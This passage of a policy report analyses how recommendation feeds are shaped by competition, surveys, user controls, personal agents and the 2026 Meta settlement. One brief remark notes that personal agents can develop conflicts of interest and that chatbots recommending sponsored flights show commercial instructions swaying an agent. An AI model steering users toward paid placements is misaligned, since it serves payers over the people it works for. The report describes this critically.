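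The sample limits how far the results generalize. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who began the survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Most participants were women, and all were students on their summer break. On average, they thought there was about a 45% chance that the large-scale Instagram study would happen. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less, so disbelief doesn't seem to explain the low valuations.

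Factors other than fear of missing out could have lowered the last set of values. The researchers promised to pay the other students whatever they required to leave the platform, so a generous participant might have chosen a shutdown partly so that the others would be paid. Other participants may dislike seeing people on their phones. To check for such effects, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 272 users of map and navigation apps the same questions. The value of these apps also fell when everyone had to give them up together, but it remained large and positive. These effects may therefore explain part of the drop for TikTok and Instagram, but probably not why their values became negative.

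The experiment measured how much students valued whole platforms, not particular ways of ranking posts. A student might love TikTok's recommendations and still wish that her friends would put their phones away. The experiment is good evidence that people are worse off if they leave a platform while their friends stay, and it shows that a provider can keep users without improving its service. A provider can also raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which make it obvious to iPhone owners when someone in a conversation doesn't have an iPhone.

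### Why rivals with the same incentives can still help

Competition can help users even though TikTok, YouTube and Instagram all want the same thing, as long as a provider wins users by treating them better. Petrol stations would all like to charge more, but competition keeps prices down because each station gains by undercutting the others.

In the two-selves model, competition would correct the provider. Suppose that two companies care only about time spent and run apps with the same clips. Each app keeps its users for 69 minutes when they want 20, and people correctly foresee how long they will stay. If one company makes its clips slightly less tempting, so that visits last 60 minutes, everyone will prefer its app. The other can win them back with visits of 50 minutes, and so on until visits last the 20 minutes that users want.

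This fails if users don't foresee the overrun or if their friends are all on one app. The claim that competitors offer no way out therefore depends on users being unable to see the difference or unwilling to leave, so it isn't an independent reason for pessimism.

Using several services makes switching easier, since a user can move ten minutes of her evening from Instagram to YouTube without closing an account. But someone who opens both apps every night never has to choose between them, and a provider that lets her leave sooner may just lose minutes to the other. Bursztyn and colleagues also found negative values among students who used more than one platform, so having an alternative did not free them from the trap.

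TikTok shows that a newcomer can break in. Its algorithm can make a video by an unknown creator go viral, so new users have something to watch before any of their friends join. Even so, the experiment gave no sign that TikTok's users are less tied to one another than Instagram's. When other students were asked to leave as well, the value of an account fell by 29% on TikTok and 21% on Instagram. Instagram responded to TikTok with Reels, which gave users another source of short videos, but a company that compares itself with rivals by the minutes users spend has little reason to offer shorter visits.

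### A model of competing recommendations

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, asked when a user would do better by comparing several platforms' recommendations than by staying with one. In their model a software agent sends each request to every platform. Each platform offers an item from its own catalogue and says how relevant it is. If the true relevance is *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, the platform reports

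$$A = r + \lambda(1-r)$$

where λ is how much it exaggerates. At λ = 0 it tells the truth, and at λ = 1 it claims a perfect match every time. The user learns the true relevance only of the item she consumes.

If the agent believes the platforms' reports, one stable outcome is for every platform to claim a perfect match. No platform can then attract more users by becoming more honest on its own. The agent can't tell the offers apart and chooses at random, so a user who started with a better-than-average platform is worse off than if she had stayed there. This happens even though Zheng and colleagues assume that platforms are paid according to how much users value what they consume, which is more favorable to users than payment by the minute.

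The agent does better if it keeps a record of how much each platform has exaggerated and discounts its claims accordingly. Let *U* be the user's average benefit with competition, *B* her benefit from staying with her original platform, and *G* what she would gain by comparing accurate descriptions. Zheng and colleagues prove that

$$U - B \;\ge\; G - \left(\frac{n\Psi}{T} + \frac{\delta}{2\nu}\right)$$

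Here *n* is the number of platforms, *T* is the number of requests, and Ψ is the amount of checking each platform's record requires. δ is the range over which a platform's exaggeration of relevance varies, and ν is how random the agent's choices are. The platforms don't have to be honest, because a platform that always exaggerates by the same amount is easy to correct for.

Suppose that *G* is 0.05, ν is 0.1, exaggeration is constant, and the agent's record uses only the latest experience with each platform, which makes Ψ almost exactly 1. The guarantee then takes effect after 200 requests with 10 platforms and after 400 requests with 20. But if exaggeration varies by as little as 0.01, the last term reaches 0.05 and the guarantee disappears. Users may still gain in practice, because the formula describes a bad case.

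Having more platforms to choose from can make a user worse off at first. Suppose her original platform is always worth 0.5 to her, and nine newcomers arrive, one worth 1 and the other eight worth nothing. If every platform claims to be a perfect match, she has to find out which claims are false, and her average over the first five requests is at most 0.3, less than the 0.5 she got before.

Zheng and colleagues also simulated 128 users making 4,096 requests each. With 16 platforms that learned how much to exaggerate, users who checked credibility were on average worse off after 64 requests than if they had stayed on their original platform. By the end they were 0.048 better off, though about a third of them were still worse off. Without the checks, the average user was worse off however many platforms there were. In a second simulation, built from Amazon data on musical instruments, the checks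 helped but left users with no clear gain over staying on their original platform, because the catalogues differed less and comparing them helped less.

Both simulations calculate benefits from the similarity between users' interests and items, not from anyone's satisfaction. The model also fixes each platform's catalogue and selection method, so competition can't lead a platform to find better items, which is one of the main things people hope competition will do. The result therefore concerns only whether users can take advantage of better recommendations that already exist.

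### Pressure from advertisers and staff

Advertisers have more bargaining power than any single user, and most don't want their brands next to abuse or spam. Pressure from them can improve the feed for everyone, but only where advertisers and users object to the same things. An advertiser has no reason to object to an inoffensive video that keeps someone up past midnight. A change that does nothing for users may also satisfy advertisers. For example, X places advertisements beside safe posts, which can leave offensive posts elsewhere in the feed.

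Employees can also object, and they see test results that users and advertisers never see. But a reorganisation can weaken their position, as happened to Amazon's search team.

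## Surveys, user controls and personal agents

Users who can't easily leave a service may still be able to influence what it shows them. The provider can survey them and use the answers in its ranking, or give them buttons and settings. Users can also change what they watch to retrain the system, or use their own software to choose for them. These approaches differ mainly in who decides how much the user's judgement counts. A provider that runs a survey decides how much weight the answers get in the ranking, while a user with her own software can decide this herself if the provider gives that software access to the service.

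### Survey answers in the ranking formula

YouTube, like TikTok, ranks videos partly by predicting how users would answer survey questions about them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on this system and a 2021 description by Goodrow, the executive who later testified about YouTube's billion-hour goal. Five of the seven platforms at their workshop said they already used item surveys.

Facebook does the same for Reels, its short videos, according to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Every day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewers to answer "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers convert each answer to yes or no and give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom reply. A small model then learns to predict the answer. Its inputs include the main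 ranking model's existing predictions of each user's behaviour, so it can learn from thousands of answers a day instead of billions of clicks.

Facebook adds the predicted survey answer to the value function as another term. Videos with a high prediction get what Meta calls a "modest boost", and those with a low prediction are ranked lower. Facebook also uses the predictions at the retrieval stage to revise its profile of each user's interests and look for different candidates.

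Meta compared the model with the rules it had previously used to guess people's interests.

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos predicted to match that did match | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Matching videos that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Both columns imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched people's interests. A rule that always predicted "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules Facebook had been using. The new model is clearly better. Out of 1,000 videos, it would pick about 410 as matches, and about 260 of those picks would be correct.

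In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If the 5.4% is a proportional rise from 39%, about two more videos in every hundred matched people's interests. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention. Meta now says that it does, but gives no figure.

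On Meta's account, the survey had little downside for Facebook beyond interrupting users, and it increased engagement. Using it therefore made business sense, but this is a weaker test of whether Facebook will put users first, because the company did not have to give anything up. The weight that the ranking gives to the survey term would be better evidence, but Meta does not disclose it. Suppose one video scores 3.0 on engagement and has a 30% chance of a "yes", while another scores 2.8 and has a 70% chance. The second video ranks higher only if the survey term's weight is above 0.5.

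Using survey answers in ranking can produce a different feed from ranking by engagement alone. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer "Is this post worth your time?", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

Some platforms also ask about a whole session, often at the start of the next one, because questions about single videos can't show that a visit went on too long. YouTube's 2023 version asked what people had experienced on their home page that day. The possible answers included complaints such as too many "clickbait" videos or too few new topics, but not "I stayed longer than I wanted to". A company that asked about this would still have to work out which videos were responsible, since one answer covers the whole session.

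### Approval from people who usually disagree

A provider can consider who liked a post as well as how many people did. Suppose that 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning users each see two posts. An attack on a politician gets 90 likes from one side and 2 from the other, while a guide to a new tax form gets 40 from each side. The attack ranks higher on total likes, by 92 to 80. If the system instead scores each post by the number of likes from the side that liked it less, the guide ranks higher, by 40 to 2. Researchers call methods of this kind *bridging-based ranking*.

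An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher in quality than comments that appealed to one side. The measures of quality included less bullying and more helpful or respectful language. Twitter used a similar idea in Birdwatch, now Community Notes, where users write corrections to misleading posts. The system favours notes that people on both sides of a dispute rate as helpful. Twitter's researchers found that these notes scored better on helpfulness and correcting false information.

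This evidence concerns comments and corrections, where agreement between opponents is a natural test of quality. That test is less suitable for a main feed. A mosque's opening times may be very useful to one group and irrelevant to another, and a system that scored every post by its less interested audience would rank them very low. The provider also loses some engagement, 12 likes out of 92 in the example.

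Bridging can also conflict with users' stated preferences. When Twitter users said which political posts they wanted, they chose fewer from the other side. A ranking that rewards agreement between opposing sides relies on the judgement of users as a group, and may go against what a particular user asks for.

### Buttons, feed choice and written instructions

User controls let people state their preferences without waiting for a survey. On Facebook, choosing "Show More" or "Show Less" temporarily raises or lowers the score of a reel and others like it, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023). Facebook added a "Not Interested" button for Reels in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025). Meta has noted that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less, so a system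 that learned only from likes would misjudge what they want.

Lowering a reel's score has a limited effect. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes a stage that narrows the candidates to roughly 10 to 100 reels before the system makes its final predictions and ranks them. A button that acts only after this stage can move an unwanted reel down the list but can't add one the system didn't select. The effect of "Show Less" is also temporary, so a user may have to repeat the request.

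Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of their users used any control other than following accounts. But even rarely used controls can improve everyone's feed if a model learns to predict when people would use them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When it trained a model on signals such as taps on the "X" button that hides a post, and used the predictions in ranking, the survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. X's August 2026 formula takes the same approach, giving a large negative weight to a predicted "not interested".

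Feed choice gives users more power than a button does, because they can turn off personalised ranking altogether. Research at Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users did so. A provider loses little by offering the choice when so few people take it. If 5% of Facebook's users switched to a chronological feed and each spent 20% less time on the site, as people did on average in the 2020 experiment, total time would fall by 1%. If Facebook made that feed the default and most people kept it, the loss could be more than ten times as large.

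Language models could make controls more flexible, because a user could ask for "more woodworking, nothing about celebrities, and no politics in the morning" instead of searching for a setting. Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, describes two research systems that take written preferences. TEARS adjusts recommendations to match them but runs on the provider's servers, so users can have it only if the provider installs it. Bonsai builds a social media feed from a user's description of what they want, and searches for posts as well as ranking them. Participants in the workshop saw promise in this idea but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write full sentences. A written request also leaves out much of the information a system needs, such as whether a joke about a politician counts as politics.

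### Why few people use controls

The Indian Express reported that lawyers at the Los Angeles trial cited an internal Meta document showing that only 1.1% of teenage users used the daily time limit. This figure is weak evidence that teenagers don't want to limit their use, because a teenager has to know that the limit exists, find it, and set it before she starts scrolling, when she least feels the need for it.

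Another Meta document, from 2021, shows how much the default setting matters. When Instagram users had to opt in to hiding the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so. When the company hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, 65% cared enough about seeing the numbers to turn them back on, and 0.72% cared enough about hiding them to turn them off. The remaining 34% or so kept whichever setting they were given. Some may have had no preference, while others may have had one too weak to make them search through the settings.

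The 0.72% is a minimum estimate of demand, and the 35% is probably too high. The 65% shows that many people will change a setting when they dislike the default and can easily find the alternative. The 1.1% for the daily limit is also a minimum. True demand is probably higher, since more than half of the teenagers in Instagram's survey found it hard to manage their time on social media.

The same issue arose with "Take a Break" at the Oakland trial. The feature prompts people to step away after scrolling for a while. According to The Jerusalem Post, Mosseri acknowledged that a low single-digit percentage of teenagers used it before Instagram made it the default in September 2024, nearly three years after its launch. TNW's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less* gives the figure as 1.8%. Mosseri objected to the emphasis on low usage, Fortune (2026) reported.

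In December 2021, Mosseri had promoted a very different number, saying that more than 90% of teenagers in early tests kept the reminders on, according to Nukta's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tools while concealing low usage rates*. Both numbers can be right if the 90% covers only teenagers who already had the reminders. If 2% of teenagers turn on a reminder and 90% of those keep it, 1.8% end up using it. That so many kept it would suggest that more of the others might have liked the feature if Instagram had switched it on for them.

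Usage also depends on how the company designs its controls. One platform at the workshop increased participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. Internal Meta documents from 2022 reported that young users rarely changed their settings, and that some found it "overwhelming" to try to change their notifications. If a provider places a control several menus deep, its data will seem to show that hardly anyone wants it. The provider also loses almost no viewing time, and can still point to the control when a critic or a court asks what it has done.

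### Retraining a feed

A user can influence her feed without special controls by watching only what she wants more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) extends the two-selves model to find out how hard this is.

In Shirali's model, the recommender offers two kinds of item, for example two kinds of video. Everyone watches the tempting kind for longer, but the user gets more out of the other kind. Some people do prefer the tempting videos, and at first the recommender can't tell the user apart from them. Her system 2 decides whether to start a video, and her system 1 decides how long she keeps watching.

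The system maximizes viewing time, so a user who wants better videos has to spend less time on the tempting ones. If she watches a tempting video for 10 minutes on average and a better one for 8, she must refuse more than a fifth of the tempting ones before the system gains viewing time by switching to the better ones. When enough other people like the tempting videos, refusing only some of them won't distinguish her from those people, and she does best to refuse them all.

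Refusing has a price, because she would have got something from the tempting video. Let *r*ₐ be what she gets from it and *r*ᵦ what she gets from a better one. By refusing she loses *r*ₐ now and gains *r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ on each later recommendation. This pays only if her horizon *H*, roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account, satisfies

$$H > \frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

A user who looks less far ahead watches whatever comes. As Shirali puts it, the algorithm then aligns her with its own objective.

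Now suppose the provider adds a button that costs her a small effort *c* to press and does nothing for her directly. Because people who like the tempting videos never bother to press it, it reveals what kind of user she is. She no longer needs to refuse the tempting videos completely and can watch almost a fraction ρ of them, where ρ is the viewing time of a better video divided by that of a tempting one (0.8 in this example). The required horizon falls to

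$$H > \frac{r_b-(\rho r_a-c)}{r_b-r_a}$$

The table uses a value of 10 for a better video and 0.4 for the effort of pressing the button.

| Value to her of a tempting video | Horizon needed without a button | Horizon needed with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 recommendations | 1.3 recommendations |
| 8 | 5 recommendations | 2 recommendations |
| 9.5 | 20 recommendations | 5.6 recommendations |

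The burden of resisting is heaviest when the tempting video is almost as good as the alternative, which is also when each bad recommendation does the least harm. But small losses add up over thousands of recommendations, and a user who never finds it worthwhile to resist on any one evening may bear all of them.

The system switches to better videos because it has learned that this user will watch them for longer in total than the tempting ones she partly refuses, rather than because it is following her request. If she pressed "Show Less" and then watched every tempting video anyway, a system that maximised viewing time would have no reason to change. This may help explain why some users find that such buttons do nothing, although a provider that wanted their judgement to count could follow the request regardless of viewing time.

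Retraining a real feed is probably harder than the model implies. Shirali assumes that users know what they get from each kind of video and that the system responds perfectly to their strategy, so a single refusal can be enough. A real system may need many refusals, and a user who sees no change after three can't tell whether to persist. The model also leaves out suppliers, who might respond by making the better videos more tempting. Shirali did not test the model on user data.

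### Protests that raise engagement

Some users try to change what other people see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, in which 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content or avoided it for this purpose. Activists have also organised campaigns to like and comment on posts they believe a platform suppresses.

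Fedorova and colleagues model a system that learns about each person partly from people with similar tastes. The system can't test every item on everyone, so it looks for the strongest patterns in a table of users and items and discards the weakest. A small group with unusual tastes forms a weak pattern, which the system may discard, showing the group whatever is popular.

Suppose 100 people like only a popular song, 4 people like only a niche song, and the system records each preference as a "1". The strength of each pattern (its *singular value*, in linear algebra) is the square root of the number of people who share it, so the popular pattern has a strength of 10 and the niche pattern a strength of 2. If the system discards patterns with a strength below 3, it recommends the popular song to all 104 people.

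Now 50 fans of the popular song help by playing the niche song enough to record a 0.8 for it. This raises the strength of the weaker pattern to 4.1, so the system keeps that pattern. The four niche fans then get their song, and the 50 fans still get the popular one because they play it more, so nobody's recommendations get worse.

The protest works with 9 to 82 participants. With fewer, the pattern is too weak. With more, so many people play both songs that the system can no longer tell the two audiences apart, and it goes back to recommending the popular song to everyone.

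Fedorova and colleagues then consider the protest's effect on the platform. If the platform's payoff is total recorded engagement, the protest raises it from 104 to 144, so participants who set out to resist the algorithm give the company more engagement to sell advertisements against. A platform that cared only about giving people what they like would also gain, because four more users now get the right song.

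The first of these gains follows from how the model defines engagement. The protesters play the niche song more without playing anything else less. People with a fixed amount of free time would have to play other songs less, so total engagement might not rise. Still, the result is a useful warning to anyone who measures a protest by how much activity it creates, because a company can profit from such a campaign without changing the system that provoked it.

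The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record the books they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it on altered records. In the altered records, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books added one of ten lesser-known books to their shelves, along with one, three or seven earlier books by the same authors. Recommendations for niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a mainstream audience.

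Coordinated campaigns also look much like manipulation by bots or rival political groups. Some platforms limit reports and blocks to prevent such manipulation, and some have considered giving accounts trust scores. Both measures could also weaken an honest protest.

### Agents that choose for the user

With a personal software agent, no one has to persuade the provider, because the agent changes the recommendations after the provider has made them. The agent can also follow the user's instructions instead of inferring their wishes from clicks.

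Most such tools reorder the items that the provider has already chosen. Sato's AgentRecommender also looks for new ones. Suppose that someone on a film's page wants ten related films, half of them from before 1990, but the site suggests only recent ones. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the site's suggestions and the user's request to a language model, which picks the film most likely to lead to something suitable.
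2. It opens that film's page in the background and adds the suggestions it finds there to the list.
3. It repeats this up to eight times, and then the language model chooses the final ten.

The model receives only titles and estimates a film's age or genre from its general knowledge, so the user doesn't need to supply a database. Sato tested the agent with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on existing datasets of films, musicians and household goods, using 100 users from each.

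| Request for a list of ten | Site's own list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | Met in 0% of cases | Met in 68% |
| Films from as many genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
| Musicians from as many genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five products below $19.99 and five at or above it | Met in 16% of cases | Met in 64% |

These differences are large, but the agent's competitors were easy to beat. The "site" was a standard algorithm that Sato ran on the same data, and it listed similar items without knowing about the request. Sato also compared the agent with iAgent, which only reorders a list. Reordering ten films can't change how many of them are old, so iAgent was bound to score the same as the site. Sato tested whether the lists had the requested mix, but not whether anyone would have enjoyed the films.

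The agent also depends on the provider. It can find only items within eight links of its starting point, and the model could learn too little about prices from product names, so success with household goods levelled off at around 60% however many pages the agent opened. Each request makes the site serve up to eight extra pages that no one views. Sato suggests that the agent could instead store suggestions from the user's ordinary browsing. Even then, a shop that had sold the top position to a supplier could no longer control whether the customer saw the supplier's product there.

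### Who decides what an agent can do

Gamba and colleagues argue that companies can prevent such agents from working without banning them. Their clearest example is the ad blocker, an earlier kind of agent that stops a browser from loading advertisements. In 2019 Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for extensions to its Chrome browser. Previously, an extension could inspect each request a page made and decide whether to block it. Under Manifest V3, it has to give Chrome its blocking rules in advance, and Google limits their number.

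Google said the change would improve security and speed. The old system did give every extension, including malicious ones, broad powers, and one study found that about 90% of the rules in a popular blocking list went unused in typical browsing. Developers disagree about how much the change weakened ad blockers in practice. But Google also sells advertising, and the change let it decide what its users could block.

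A company can also offer its own agent. Google's Chrome browser now has a built-in filter that removes only the advertising formats that an industry coalition co-founded by Google considers unacceptable. Independent agents can also develop a conflict of interest. From 2011, the company behind Adblock Plus let "non-intrusive" advertisements through by default and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. A personal shopping agent could earn money the same way. Chatbots that recommend sponsored flights show how easily commercial instructions can influence such an agent.

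Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it became the usual standard within about a year. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a new foundation whose board consists of companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI. Anyone can publicly propose changes to the protocol, but no organisation representing users is guaranteed a board seat, and people harmed by a decision have no formal way to challenge it.

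This threat is less direct than Google's power over Chrome. The board decides on budgets, investments and membership but doesn't write the standard. Anyone can still run their own agent and connect it to their own services. The companies that host most people's agents have more immediate power, because they choose which services those agents may contact. A social network or shop can also refuse to offer a connection, regardless of the standard.

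However, shutting agents out can drive users away. When Forbes made visitors turn off their ad blockers to read its site, engagement fell, especially among less loyal readers. A softer approach, offering less intrusive advertisements, kept more of the audience and gradually persuaded some people to allow advertising. People who dislike Chrome's restrictions can also move to Firefox, which kept the old extension system, but their leaving doesn't change the rules for those who stay.

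Users benefited from spam filtering even though they did not control the agent doing it. In the early years, volunteers kept public lists of abusive senders, and people could argue openly about who belonged on them. Large email companies later replaced these lists with models trained on private data, and much less spam reached people's inboxes. Small senders now often can't find out why their messages don't arrive, and the intended recipients have no say in the rules.

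## How law and litigation change the provider's incentives

A court or legislature can order a provider to change its feed, which users can only request. Legal rules act on different parts of a recommender system, so even a rule that sounds severe may not change the ranking.

| What the rule changes | Example | What the provider still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | California's ban on personalised feeds for under-16s | How to rank without personal data |
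| The default | Meta's two-hour daily limit for teenagers | What to show during the two hours |
| The user's options | The European right to a feed without profiling | Which feed people see first |
| Disclosure | The European duty to explain the main ranking criteria | The criteria |
| The price of harm | Damages, penalties and fines | Whether the harm is worth paying for |

Money owed for past conduct gives a profit-seeking company reason to change its behavior only if it expects to pay again for behaving the same way. A verdict's implications for later cases can therefore matter more than the sum awarded.

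### Two verdicts in March 2026

The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube liable awarded the plaintiff $6 million. Her lawyers attacked the design of the services rather than particular posts, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. An award of $6 million is trivial for companies of this size, but many other people have brought similar claims. If 5,000 people sued and one in ten won the same amount, the companies would owe $3 billion.

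In the same month, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people in New Mexico about how safe its services were for children. That is roughly $175 for each of the state's 2.1 million or so residents. At the same rate, payments for the whole country would total about $60 billion. Other states have different laws and might have lost their cases, but the figure helps explain why Meta would want to settle with all of them at once.

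New Mexico also won a much larger penalty in a separate case about user data and content moderation. Hindustan Times' *Meta's Q3 profits dip nearly 50% after $18 billion legal settlement* (2026) reports that a judge set the penalty at $25 billion in October, after a jury counted more than 43 million violations. That is about $580 per violation, and state law allows up to $5,000. The case did not concern addictive design, but it shows how large a penalty can become when a court counts violations by the size of the audience.

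### What Meta agreed to change

The Oakland trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled with the states on 26 August. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the agreement, by its terms, sets no standard of care or precedent in states that did not take part.

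The main terms for users under 18 appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Two of these terms become stricter if other platforms accept similar duties.

| Default that only a parent can lift | At first | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

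The settlement's text applies the one-hour limit to each app, with two hours for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta must also block notifications by default at night and during school hours, hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, and answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Teenagers can choose a non-personalised feed. They can also turn off autoplay, and parents can make either choice the default, according to EPIC, a privacy campaign group. The deadlines run from 27 August, so the feed option is due around the end of December 2026 and the time limits around the end of February 2027.

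None of these terms specifies what Meta's ranking should optimize for. Meta can still choose posts for a 15-year-old by predicted engagement and approve changes to the formula because they raise time spent. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the deal doesn't address infinite scroll either (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* makes the same complaint about the whole agreement, arguing that Meta gave up like counts but kept the incentive that led it to build them.

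The two-selves model gives an idea of how much a time limit can do on its own. Suppose the user who wants 20 minutes of clips on average but stays for 69 makes one visit a day. Her visits vary in length, so a limit cuts off the longest ones.

| Daily limit | Average minutes | Unwanted minutes | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 49 | 51 |
| Two hours | 62 | 42 | 58 |
| One hour | 45 | 26 | 69 |

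If the clips stay the same, the two-hour limit removes about a seventh of her unwanted time and the one-hour limit nearly half. But the provider may change them. Without a limit, a provider that makes its clips too tempting loses the user altogether. A one-hour limit removes that risk, because she would gain about 54 from an hour's visit even if the clips were impossible to resist, and so would still come. A provider that wanted only her time would therefore make the clips as tempting as it could. She would still be better off than under the worst unlimited feed, which leaves her with nothing, but the limit would have made the ranking itself worse.

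Meta also has to show "productive pause" prompts, which might interrupt some of those visits. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, objected that the settlement relies too heavily on parents and does not change the default algorithms that keep children from leaving. The time limit and the night block apply even if a parent never looks at the settings, which is an advantage over a voluntary timer, but in that case the child also gets the personalised feed by default.

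### What the auditor can see

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance, for five years according to EPIC. Bansal and Hendrix explain that the auditor can examine staff, systems, raw data and internal documents as needed to evaluate how Meta carries out the terms, and can take concerns directly to a committee of up to six attorneys general. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

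Those powers go well beyond those of outside researchers. The auditor could use them to settle factual questions that Meta's published figures leave open, such as how many teenagers reach the limit and how many parents lift it. But the terms define the auditor's task, and none of them covers the ranking objective. Evidence that Instagram had released a ranking change because it added sessions, even though survey answers got worse, would not by itself show a breach.

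Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then depend on the attorneys general to tell them whether the limits work.

### A price on rivals' cooperation

About $12 billion of the $17.1 billion settlement is guaranteed, spread over ten years. The states receive most of the rest only if Meta's rivals accept equivalent restrictions and comparable payments. According to Meta, as reported by Scientific American, the condition is that YouTube and TikTok adopt one-hour limits, a night-time mode and age verification, and match Meta's further $5.3 billion. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) says the two companies would split that amount between them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate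 Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) says the total of about $18 billion given in some reports includes a separate agreement with Texas.

Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers restricted on one app simply move to another. If so, a company that restricts teenagers loses them to its competitors. This is the opposite of the case where two apps compete for users by making visits shorter, and we would expect it if teenagers don't foresee how long they will stay or don't want to miss what their friends are doing. The survey of students who would have paid for everyone on campus to leave TikTok is stronger support for a common rule than Meta's argument, because a girl who has to stop at ten misses much less if her friends have to stop then too.

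It's odd, though, for a company to offer to pay more when it gets what it asked for. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets the clause as protection for Meta, which pays less if its rivals stay out and take its users. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes it as a bounty that a corporation pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors, and says she has found no precedent.

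The amounts support Keller's reading, or else suggest that Meta doubted it would have to pay. Over ten years, $5.3 billion is $530 million a year. Zuckerberg put teenagers at less than 1% of Instagram's revenue, and Meta's total revenue was $201 billion in 2025, so teenagers bring in less than $2 billion a year. Meta would be giving up the equivalent of more than a quarter of that revenue for its rivals' cooperation. The offer could make sense if Meta values teenagers mainly as future adult users, or wants to raise its rivals' costs. It would also make sense if it was unlikely to be taken up and mostly made the headline figure larger.

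By early November neither YouTube nor TikTok had joined. TikTok had instead made its own deal with Alabama in September, with similar-looking concessions, some worded identically. Keller reports that Alabama gets $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Alabama therefore has a financial interest in other states accepting the terms it negotiated. Those terms may be good, but that interest makes Alabama's officials poorly placed to judge whether they are too weak.

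States have other ways to put pressure on rival companies. Schatz reports in *Connecticut AG* that Connecticut's attorney general named TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube among the next targets.

### The cost against Meta's profit

Meta (2026) recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in its third-quarter results. Operating income for the quarter was $12.99 billion, and would have been $22.88 billion without the charge. The settlement therefore reduced the quarter's operating income by 43%, or about 40 days' worth. The $6 million from Los Angeles equals about 35 minutes of operating income before the charge.

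The charge is smaller than the $12.7 billion in guaranteed payments given in Meta's statement, probably because Meta will make them over ten years. At an interest rate of 5%, ten equal yearly payments adding up to that sum are worth about $9.8 billion today. That is close to the whole charge, which suggests that Meta does not expect to pay the conditional part.

The Center for Digital Democracy compared the yearly cost of $1.7 billion with about ten days of Meta's annual profit. At the third quarter's rate of profit without the charge, it would be nearer eight days. Both the quarterly and yearly comparisons are fair. Losing forty days' profit in one quarter is enough to get a board's attention, but Meta could easily afford to lose eight days' profit a year.

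Investors seemed unworried by the legal charge. Meta's shares rose 2.9% after the results came out, and revenue was up 26% from a year earlier, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Associated Press, 2026). Net income more than tripled despite the legal charge, but only because a tax charge of nearly $16 billion had depressed the year-earlier figure. *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* (Patton, 2026) noted that the legal costs barely came up on the call with analysts.

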